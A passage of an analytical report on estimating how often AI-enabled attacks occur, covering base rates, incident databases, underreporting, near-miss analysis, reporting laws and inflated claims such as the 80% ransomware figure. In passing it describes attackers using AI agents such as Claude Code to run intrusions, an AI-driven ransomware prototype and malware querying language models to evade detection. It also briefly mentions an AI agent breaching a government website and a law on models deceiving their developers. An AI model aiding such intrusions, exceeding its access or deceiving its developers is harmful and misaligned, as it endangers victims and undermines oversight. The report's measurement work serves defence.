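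The experts' figure is also still a belief. They may know of cases the police never announced, or they may be generalising from a few memorable ones. Government agencies with access to closed files could settle this by counting the cases, and Righetti suggests that these agencies have more ways than outsiders to reduce the uncertainty.

The ricin gap matters for the epidemic estimate because he assumed there that two errors in the count of weapon-seekers roughly cancel. The database misses attempts, which makes the rate too low, and most people who seek a biological weapon do not want an epidemic, which makes it too high. Rose Hadshar, who built a separate database for him, reviewed organisations that had pursued such weapons since 1970 and judged which ones would have chosen a pandemic agent if they could. Her judgements imply about 2.5 relevant cases, or a rate of 0.002, roughly a fifth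 of his 0.01. If epidemic attempts went unrecorded as often as the experts think ricin plots do, correcting for missing cases would multiply the rate by 30, and a fivefold reduction would not cancel that. It is unclear whether they do, because a month of work on a virus could leave more traces than making ricin, but the police might also take more care to keep it quiet.

### Which class is the right one?

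Any event belongs to many classes at once. If a biologist released a virus, the event would be an act of terrorism, a mass murder, an employee's abuse of a position of trust and the start of an epidemic. Each class has its own rate, and nothing about the event determines which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the reference class problem is the real obstacle to judging the probability of a single case, even for people who define probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. They still need a reason to hold one degree of belief over another, and that reason usually comes from comparing cases. The article draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that every account of probability informative enough to guide action faces some version of the problem.

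Hájek thought part of the puzzle disappears if we accept that a probability is always relative to something. The rate of murder among pilots and the rate of plotting among American adults can both be correct, because they measure different things. He conceded that this does not tell anybody which rate to rely on when making a decision, which is what an analyst estimating a threat needs to know.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistics can help people who make many predictions at once to choose a reference class, but cannot settle the choice for an individual case. A car insurer can group drivers by age, mileage or postcode, see which grouping best predicted last year's claims, and use that one. Nobody can run this test on epidemics started with an AI's help, because there are no past outcomes to compare with the predictions.

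Choosing a reference class also means choosing which years to include. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s. A forecast for the peak years based on the quiet ones would have been too low by a factor of three or more, and a forecast for a quiet decade based on the peak would probably be too high. Terrorists' preferred weapons and causes change over time, and press coverage of one attack may encourage others.

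The freedom to choose a reference class makes it easy to pick one that gives the answer one already wanted. Someone who wants to dismiss the risk can count epidemics caused by lone attackers and report zero, while someone who wants to raise the alarm can count every threat that mentions a germ and get hundreds from one man in Oklahoma. Both can defend their counts. Righetti points out that even with similar models, the political scientists Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

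The best reply is to use several classes and publish all of them. The rates in the table run from 0.0025 to 0.3, a factor of 120. Reporting that range shows readers how little can be concluded from the record, and lets anyone who prefers a different class see how much it changes the rate. Announcing the classes and planned adjustments before doing the arithmetic also helps, because it makes an inconvenient class harder to drop.

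Some reference classes are more useful as limits than as estimates. If epidemic terrorism is surely rarer than mass shootings, the rate of mass shootings is a ceiling, and nobody has to decide how similar the two crimes are. Averaging all the classes together loses this advantage. The ordinary average of 0.0025, 0.01 and the survey's highest figure of 100 is about 33, almost all of which comes from the survey figure. The geometric average, the cube root of their product, is about 0.14, some 240 times lower. An analyst who treats the 100 as a ceiling doesn't have to choose between the two averages.

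Treating an estimate as a ceiling is also a judgement, and it can hide the same bias. Righetti gave the survey less weight because its answers looked unreasonably high to him, but someone who had already made up his mind would do the same. The figure of 2,000 plotters a year is a good reason to discount the top of the range, but not a survey answer of 0.1, which would mean two attempts a year.

Agreement between reference classes can also be misleading, because they may share a flaw. The counts of weapon-seekers and presidential plots both rely on what became public. If the police keep most foiled plots quiet, both rates are too low, even though they are within a factor of four of each other.

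### Ignoring the base rate

A base rate is useful only to people who keep it in mind when they see more striking evidence. Base-rate neglect means judging a probability from vivid or specific evidence while ignoring how common such events are.

Suppose an AI system triples the chance that an untrained person who attempts a certain attack will succeed, from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If 50 people a year make the attempt, the AI adds an average of one successful attack every thousand years. A headline that AI triples the danger would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that an attack is likely.

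The same tripling could matter a great deal for a different attack. If five million people a year attempt it, as may be true of some online fraud, the AI adds 100 successes a year. If a single success could kill a million people, even one extra success every thousand years amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The concern in these cases comes from the number of attempts or the size of the harm, which the word "triples" doesn't convey.

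Base rates matter just as much when people try to tell whether an attack involved AI. Suppose 1% of malicious software is AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of the AI-written programs but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 malicious programs, 100 are AI-written, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 that people wrote. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged programs are AI-written, so a flag is right about 8% of the time.

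A company that published the number of flags as its estimate would overstate the amount of AI-written malware almost elevenfold. It could correct for this if it knew the detector's error rates. The detector flagged 10.8% of programs. Subtracting the 10% false alarm rate and dividing by 80%, the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, gives the correct figure of 1%. But when AI-written programs are this rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. If the false alarm rate were really 9%, the same 10.8% would mean that 2.2% of the programs were AI-written, and if the rate were 10.8%, none would be.

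More evidence can overcome a low base rate. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, a program that both detectors flag has a 45% chance of being AI-written. In practice, two detectors often rely on the same features and make the same mistakes, so a second flag may add much less evidence.

Warning signs about people have the same problem. Righetti's rate for biologists with doctorates is 0.3 per million a year. If a suspicious behaviour is a thousand times more common among those planning an attack than among the others, a biologist who shows it has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of planning one. That may justify a quiet check because the possible harm is so large, but nearly everyone checked will be innocent.

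### Taking zero as the base rate

The opposite error is to set the base rate at zero because no incidents have been recorded. Multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so the estimate of the risk AI adds will also be zero, however much AI helps an attacker.

When a class of events has no recorded cases, an analyst can widen it until it contains some, then adjust for the difference. Lone attackers have caused no engineered epidemics, but 13 individuals sought biological agents other than toxins in about 30 years. The analyst can start from those 13 and estimate how many would have wanted an epidemic. This takes more work than writing down zero, and the estimate may be wrong, but other people can check and dispute each step.

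An estimate of zero can quickly become outdated, as hacking shows. Someone using only the 2024 cases in *AI Hacking Incidents* might have estimated that AI did some of the work by itself in 0% of attacks, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of only about 11%. Among the 2026 cases, the share was 45%. A wider reference class that included computer worms would have ruled out zero from the start, because worms had been spreading from machine to machine without anyone directing them for decades.

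## What incident databases count and miss

Base rates for attacks that use AI usually rely on counts from incident databases. An attack enters a database only after several people in turn have passed on information about it, and it can be lost at any stage.

### From an attack to an entry

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and attacks a small accounting firm in Portugal. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel with six filters between an attack like this and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record the case and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions.

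A firm hit by ransomware will notice, because the attacker has to demand payment. Recognising AI's part is harder, since the technician who restores the files has no reason to ask whether AI wrote the malicious code. When Mengesha and colleagues tried to count AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms, they found no source that sorted breaches by AI involvement, so they assumed that practically every sophisticated attack on the sector used AI somehow. Under that assumption, a count of AI-enabled attacks is practically the same as a count of sophisticated attacks, so it can't show what AI changed.

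The firm then decides whether to tell anyone. Judging by fraud, few victims do. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles consumer complaints. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. If victims of this kind of fraud complained at the same rate, there were about 92,000 of them.

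Large companies also keep quiet because of the risk of lawsuits. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand a company's internal documents, and a candid account of a harm and its causes would help them win. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) gave this as the reason that the AI Incident Database, a public collection he founded, has received so little from the companies that know most about AI failures.

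If the Portuguese firm does talk, the story may reach only a local newspaper. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Editors can search for the missing cases, but this distorts the count in another way. Reports of AI-made election videos led Atherton (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) to search Kosovo's media for earlier cases that the international press had missed. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. He had also searched Balkan news sources in the previous quarter, and no one has done the same for most other regions.

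Incidents also have to be rated for severity, and experts can disagree. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models did at least as well when compared with the ratings the two reviewers later agreed on, but this is a weak test because the reviewers' initial ratings differed so much.

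An attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was much easier for a database to record. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies, so Anthropic had direct evidence of the attack and of AI's part in it. It chose to publish, and the press reported the story. The software behind the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) labelled the case an incident because some of the break-ins had succeeded. If the same group had run an openly available model on its own computers, no AI company would have had logs of the attack.

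Losses compound across the filters. If each of the six let through 70% of attacks, about 12% would reach the database, and that 12% is the detection probability in the formulas for an empty record. If each let through 80%, about 26% would reach it, and the database would have more than twice as many entries for the same number of attacks.

### Three kinds of record

Press-based collections, such as the AI Incident Database, are the broadest. Volunteers send reports to the database, and editors decide what to include. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the reading habits of a small group shape much of what it holds. The database rarely shows what happened after an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that only 48 of 962 incidents had a tag for a response from a developer, a deployer or anyone else. *Incident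 Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents by type but seldom enough to find their causes.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* with software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI stories into incidents, where harm happened, and hazards, where harm plausibly could happen. In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Its entries for 10 November include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI.

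The monitor groups articles about an event for four days, after which it is likely to record a new article as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues encountered such duplicates when they searched the monitor for chatbots that had encouraged users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

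A third collection, the tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity. All of them come from the AI Incident Database, so a trend that appears in both collections has only one source. The OECD's monitor probably draws on many of the same news stories.

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a ledger of cyberattacks only, and each entry represents one operation. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It also grades the evidence that attackers used AI:

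| Grade | What it requires | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as logs or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

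Only 57 of the 289 entries, about one in five, have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have a single publisher, and 31 are known only through another incident database. A case can be "confirmed" on the word of one company, which may be the only one able to check it. The timing of one publisher's announcements can also substantially affect a year's count. Eight of the 27 entries for 2024 are groups that OpenAI named in two announcements, one in February and one in October.

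AI companies' own misuse data give the most direct view of attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them. The researchers matched 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They found that 574 of the accounts had sought help with developing tools such as malicious software, but only 54 had used AI for lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in.

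No outsider could have produced those figures, but they cover only one company's customers. They leave out anyone who used a rival's model or an open one, and one person may have held several accounts. The catalogue also has no code for using an AI agent to link the stages of an attack, which is what distinguished the group behind the November 2025 campaign. That group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used about as many techniques as dozens of accounts that scored as medium risk.

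### Why entries grow

The ledger's count almost tripled between 2024 and 2025, and by mid-November 2026 it was on pace for about 200 entries in the year. More attacks would produce that pattern, but so would more attention or better attribution. Suppose that between 2024 and 2025 attacks rose by half, investigators became 40% more likely to recognise AI's part in an attack, and those who recognised it became 40% more likely to publish. The count would then grow by a factor of 2.9 (1.5 × 1.4 × 1.4), enough to account for the whole increase.

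The ledger may exaggerate the growth in attacks because of when it was compiled. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) explained that he had built the site over the previous few weeks. He was therefore looking for attacks from 2023 and 2024 long after news coverage had faded, and for those from 2026 while reports were still appearing. Better detection can also inflate a company's figures. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year they studied and 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the rise.

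*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how to insure AI agents, argues that public interest in AI inflates the count in the AI Incident Database, while the count also falls because journalists stop covering harms that have become routine. It suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect, in which case attacks are growing faster than the entries indicate. News coverage can also increase as danger falls. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while the accidents became rarer.

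A measure of exposure, such as miles driven, can help show whether incidents are rising because a technology is becoming more dangerous or because people are using it more. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million over the same period. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

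Attackers don't report how many attacks they attempt. Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate how many AI-enabled attacks financial firms faced, successful or not, so they declined to say whether the danger per attack was rising or falling. Analysts can still hold constant some of the factors that affect which incidents get counted. If the same detector, with known error rates, checked a random sample of malicious software every year, press interest could not explain a rise in the AI-written code it detected. Security firms could also publish how many cases they examined for signs of AI, along with how many they found. If a firm found AI in 10 of 100 cases one year and 30 of 300 the next, its count tripled only because it examined three times as many cases.

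### Estimating attacks that no list contains

Two incomplete lists of attacks can be used to estimate roughly how many attacks are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some of the fish in a lake and checking how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose one list has 100 attacks, another has 80, and 20 appear on both. The first list includes a quarter of the attacks on the second. If it also includes a quarter of all attacks, there were about 400 in total. The two lists together contain 160, so about 240 are missing from both.

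This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list doesn't change an attack's chance of being on the other. Two editors who read the same newspapers break that assumption. If their shared reading raised the overlap from 20 to 40, the estimated total would fall to 200, because the lists would look more complete than they are. If an analyst fails to recognise that two entries describe the same attack, the estimate will be too high. An attack that nobody noticed has no chance of appearing on either list, so comparing the lists can't account for it.

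Researchers have used the overlap between sources to estimate the number of other hidden events. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimated that records cover 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and omit 608 to 1,390. It warns that if a database keeps only the first few sources for each event, the overlap will look too small. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using the method on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, though its tests use only synthetic data.

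The assumption fails badly for the hacking ledger. The statistician Anne Chao's formula estimates the minimum number of unseen cases by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. The ledger has 201 attacks reported by one publisher and at most 57 reported by exactly two, so the formula gives at least 350 unseen attacks. But it assumes that each publisher had some chance of reporting every attack. Many of the 201 have one publisher because only that company held the evidence, which makes single reports common even if few attacks are missing. The estimate could be much too high, or much too low if most attacks leave no evidence that any publisher can see.

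### When the crime is common

A long record of real cases doesn't guarantee a firm baseline. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compared 27 estimates of the yearly global cost of cybercrime. Published figures ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and vendors may have inflated many of the headline figures for commercial reasons. GovAI combined a UK government survey of businesses, a US academic survey of individuals and security spending figures to estimate a cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

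Some AI companies' safety rules call for extra precautions if a model could add around $100 billion in damage. That would be a 20% rise in cybercrime damage at GovAI's central estimate of the current total, a doubling at the low end of its interval, and a 10% rise at the high end. GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to show such an increase directly, so a model could push damage past a company's limit without this showing up in the annual totals. Victim surveys at least don't depend on press coverage, because they include people who never reported anything.

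### Learning from attacks that almost worked

When there are no completed attacks to count, an analyst can count precursors, which are events that complete some but not all of the steps to a serious attack. Nuclear engineers have the most developed method for turning precursors into probabilities. They start with risk models like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues describe how the study broke a reactor accident into smaller failures and gave each a probability.

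In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and an operator closed off the leak before the core melted. A 1978 count of meltdowns at US commercial plants of that type would have been zero and would have left out this near miss. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, the same combination of a stuck valve and reduced cooling melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

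The commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which dates from 1979, reviews the reports that plant operators must file. Analysts treat the failures that happened as certain and use the plant's risk model to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and one of its two emergency generators won't start. If the second generator fails in 1 of 50 such events, and the last cooling system then fails in 1 of 100, the event had a 1 in 5,000 chance of damaging the core. When a safety system was broken but nothing else went wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. The programme counts an event as a precursor when the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor when it is at least one in a thousand. Adding the probabilities across all plants gives an index of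 how close the industry came to an accident, even in years without one.

An AI version would need a similar chain of steps for each class of attack. Suppose a DNA supplier blocks an order from someone who has used a chatbot to plan an epidemic. An analyst might judge that screening misses one such order in five and that a person with the DNA would succeed one time in a hundred. The event would then count as a 1 in 500 chance of an epidemic. Five such cases in a year would add up to a 1% chance, and other people could check each step of the estimate. The record of hacking incidents already contains some possible precursors. In 2024 scammers impersonated the chief executives of LastPass, Ferrari and Wiz with what appeared to be cloned voices. They reached the companies' employees but didn't convince them, so an analyst would need to estimate how often such a call would succeed.

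Security analysts often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so an attacker with working malicious software and no known victim scores zero. Guru and colleagues added the components of their risk score instead, to keep such cases visible. Their score ranks accounts by how worrying they are, but it isn't a probability. A precursor analysis would keep the multiplication and replace the zero with the chance that the attacker would have found a victim.

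The comparison with reactors has limits. Unlike a stuck valve, an attacker whose order is blocked can try another supplier, so scoring one attempt may understate the danger. The chances for the remaining steps also change with each new AI model, and any estimates of them would be guesses at present.

A bigger obstacle is that few people have to report near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, but it depends mostly on news stories, and the press seldom covers crimes that nearly happened. The OECD's hazards category is too broad to serve as a record of precursors, since it includes job forecasts and trade lobbying. Voluntary reporting has problems even in aviation. Pilots in Greece told researchers that fear of blame and damage to their careers kept them from reporting incidents. Confidentiality might help. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*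 describes a site where companies can privately report attacks on AI systems to MITRE, a US non-profit.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union require some AI companies to report incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU law has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medicine.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
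|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm; model theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours |
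| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to infrastructure | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |

None of these laws requires an authority to publish individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports in the EU go to different bodies that have no mandate to combine them. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year starting in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues expect the laws to add little to the public data.

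The thresholds also exclude most attacks. The ransomware attack on the Portuguese firm falls far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nothing Anthropic published about the November 2025 espionage campaign suggests it came close. Anthropic's five biology cases involved no such harm either, and the company disclosed them by choice. California's clause on deceptive models is the closest to a duty to report precursors, because it applies before anyone is hurt, but it covers only a model's behaviour towards its developer, not the actions of attackers.

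Governments may widen these duties. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026, the prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reporting. In the United States, a bill called H.R. 9333 would define terms such as "hazard" and "misuse" and set out steps toward federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because governments already run systems for sharing software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to oppose a reporting system that doesn't document their liability.

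If California's first summary lists no incidents, that would be better evidence than a news search that finds none, because developers who stayed silent would be breaking the law. The summary would still cover only harms that were above the threshold and that a developer had discovered and traced to its own model.

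## How AI threat claims become inflated

The record of AI attacks is too short because some attacks go unreported. Public claims about these attacks, however, often exaggerate, because a weak finding can sound stronger each time somebody restates it. The original documents behind three prominent claims from 2025 and 2026 are public, so readers can check where the wording changed and what was counted.

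### The 80% ransomware figure

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's business school and two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for measuring cyber risk, released the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", already made a stronger claim.

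The figure of 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight criminal groups, including 815 by a group called LockBit. If a group had used a chatbot to polish one email, all its attacks would have counted. The paper gives no test for whether a group used AI, and some of its examples are doubtful. It lists WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as AI-powered attacks. It also describes LockBit's software as using AI to choose when to start encrypting files, often at night or on weekends, but criminals could choose the same times without AI.

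The 2,811 attacks are the 2024 total for only ten groups, though most readers would assume they are all the recorded ransomware attacks. A later table in the paper presents these groups as the top ten "AI Associated" groups. The 20% of attacks not counted as involving AI are the 539 by two of the ten, Play and Medusa. If the table's heading were right, the share involving AI would be 100%. Neither percentage measures how much of the world's ransomware involved AI.

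A stricter definition gives a much lower share. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026) traced flaws in FunkLocker, ransomware used by the group FunkSec, to code templates produced by WormGPT, an AI model without safeguards. FunkSec is one of the eight groups, and its 74 attacks make up 2.6% of the 2,811. The real share could be well above that, since few criminals leave such clear traces, but the working paper provides no basis for estimating it.

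The claim became stronger as others repeated it. MIT CAMS, the centre that published the paper, wrote in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that its researchers had determined that "80% of ransomware attacks are now powered by AI". In *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025), Sivesind wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and described criminals deploying AI agents that ran whole campaigns. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, presented the remaining 20% as a separate finding, although nobody had checked those attacks for AI.

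Security researchers read the paper itself in late October. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous". Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, noted that the paper cited advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency, none of which mentions AI. By 31 October MIT had taken the paper offline. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), by the same writer who had earlier repeated the figure, included a reply from Michael Siegel, the paper's lead author. He said its main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. He may be right about all three, but the paper could not have measured AI use in ransomware to two decimal places if nobody has yet found a way to measure it.

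Safe Security had an interest in the conclusion because it markets an AI-driven product. The paper advised organisations to embrace AI in managing cyber risk, citing a page on the company's website. Gooding also pointed out that the MIT centre is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate. This doesn't prove that anyone adjusted the figure, but it gave the authors less reason to question a high one. Church, in *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still recommends the paper's AI-based defences, under an editor's note that MIT has removed references to the paper.

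### A prototype with no victims

On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sends fixed prompts to an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. The model writes short scripts that list the victim's files, inspect them, copy out selected data and encrypt it. Because the model writes new scripts each time, the program's behaviour can vary slightly, which makes it harder for security software to recognise.

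ESET also said in its announcement that nobody had seen PromptLock in an actual attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. That caveat spread less widely than the word "first". Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University built PromptLock to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and ESET found it there. The program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

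On 3 September ESET acknowledged the university's work but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a kind of program, but most readers would expect a "case" to have a victim, and PromptLock had none. Tom's Hardware's correction, *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, still reported that ESET had announced a discovery "in the wild", which ESET had expressly ruled out.

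PromptLock also has an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), which reports that the prototype caused no actual harm. Anyone who quoted the monitor's total as a number of attacks would wrongly include PromptLock.

A university team built working ransomware around a free model in 2025, so a criminal group could probably have done the same. An analyst can use this prototype to judge how hard one step of an attack is, but it does not count as an attack.

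### An 89% rise without a total

The security company CrowdStrike was more careful about what it had counted. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. Read literally, that covers every attack by a group that has adopted AI, including attacks in which AI played no part. Siegel and colleagues used the same unit, but CrowdStrike did not present its result as a share of all attacks.

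CrowdStrike (2026) dropped the distinction in its own publicity, headlining its press release "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) then opened by reporting that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled. The full report also gives a 42% increase in the number of software flaws that attackers exploited before the flaws became public, but the press release misstated this as a share, "42% of vulnerabilities".

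The executive summary compares the two years in percentages without giving the number of attacks in either. It names four of the 281 groups the company tracks as examples of AI users, but doesn't give the total number the company classes as AI-enabled. The 89% rise could therefore be from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. Without the attack counts, readers are likely to neglect the base rate.

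The count of attacks by AI-enabled groups can also rise because more groups are classed as AI-enabled. Suppose CrowdStrike gave 10 groups that label in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and each group carried out 100 attacks a year. The count would rise 90%, from 1,000 to 1,900, although no group had attacked more often. CrowdStrike did report that most groups that adopted AI increased their attacks, so relabelling is unlikely to explain everything. But investigators have more chances to notice AI use by a group that attacks often, so groups whose attacks were increasing anyway may be more likely to get the label.

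To measure AI's contribution, an analyst would need the growth rate for groups that had not adopted AI. AI might explain most of the 89% increase if those groups' attacks stayed flat, but little of it if their attacks rose by 80%. CrowdStrike's other growth rates don't provide that comparison. Incidents linked to North Korea, for example, rose by 130%, partly because activity doubled at Famous Chollima, a group that uses AI to create fake job applicants and then work inside companies under false names. AI may have let each operative run more identities, or the group may have recruited more operatives. CrowdStrike also sees attacks partly through its customers' computers, so an increase in customers could raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed constant.

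Palmer reported less dramatic findings further down. CrowdStrike's researchers thought that attackers were mostly using AI to improve existing methods. They also found that LameHug, a Russian espionage program that queries a language model while it runs, was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

### Inflation without numbers

On 22 October 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a post titled "Breaking news: U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents". He listed a news report about agents accessing bank accounts, cyberattacks in Japan that the government thought might involve Chinese AI models, a Latin American "Cybercartel", deepfakes, and an attack on refrigeration systems in France that "may have been facilitated by agents". Marcus saw these events as confirming his earlier prediction of a "perfect storm in cybersecurity", and argued that regulation must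 reach beyond the most advanced models.

In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) compared the post with tactics he had documented in earlier American debates about cybersecurity. One tactic, which he called conflation, combines different threats into one that looks larger. Marcus's list included attacks that used AI, attacks that may not have, disinformation, and AI's effects on education. Lawson objected that no single response could deal with all of these.

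He also found strategic ambiguity, or wording vague enough for readers to fill in the gaps. For example, "may have been facilitated by agents" can lead readers to assume that agents were involved. The page Marcus linked to as support did not mention AI agents, and experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet.

Lawson called it "appropriation" when people use alarm about one event to warn about another. He also found it in coverage by the Associated Press, which reported that it was unclear whether the French attack involved AI, then quoted a computer scientist who suggested that an AI laboratory's experiment might have caused it. The last tactic he described was determinism, presenting a possible future as certain, as when the same scientist said that people should "absolutely expect" more such attacks.

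Marcus has a reasonable defence. He wrote "may", and investigators had not ruled out agents. The rest of his list doesn't depend on the French refrigerators, and because he predicted several kinds of trouble at once, his prediction has to be checked against several kinds of event. If criminals in Japan were using cheaper Chinese models, rules that covered only the most advanced systems would not apply to those models, whatever happened in France.

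Lawson's criticism of the French example still holds. By October 2026 an AI agent "may" have helped with almost any cyberattack, so the word didn't distinguish this attack from others. His categories are less useful for judging whether a warning is true, because people also use vague and alarming language about real dangers. Spotting one of these tactics is a reason to look for the evidence, but it doesn't show that there is none.

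### When exposed hype looks like safety

After the MIT paper appeared, Beaumont wrote that he had "never seen an 'AI ransomware' incident ever", and other incident responders agreed. They see a lot of ransomware, so their experience counts against the 80% figure. It is weaker evidence that criminals were not using AI at all, because responders can easily miss AI's role in an attack.

Some criminals were already using AI in their attacks. The Infosecurity Magazine article that corrected the PromptLock story also described a criminal who had used Claude to develop, refine and distribute several ransomware variants. In another case, an attacker had used AI to make tactical decisions and write tailored ransom demands. Google's analysts later observed malware that used language models in real attacks, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

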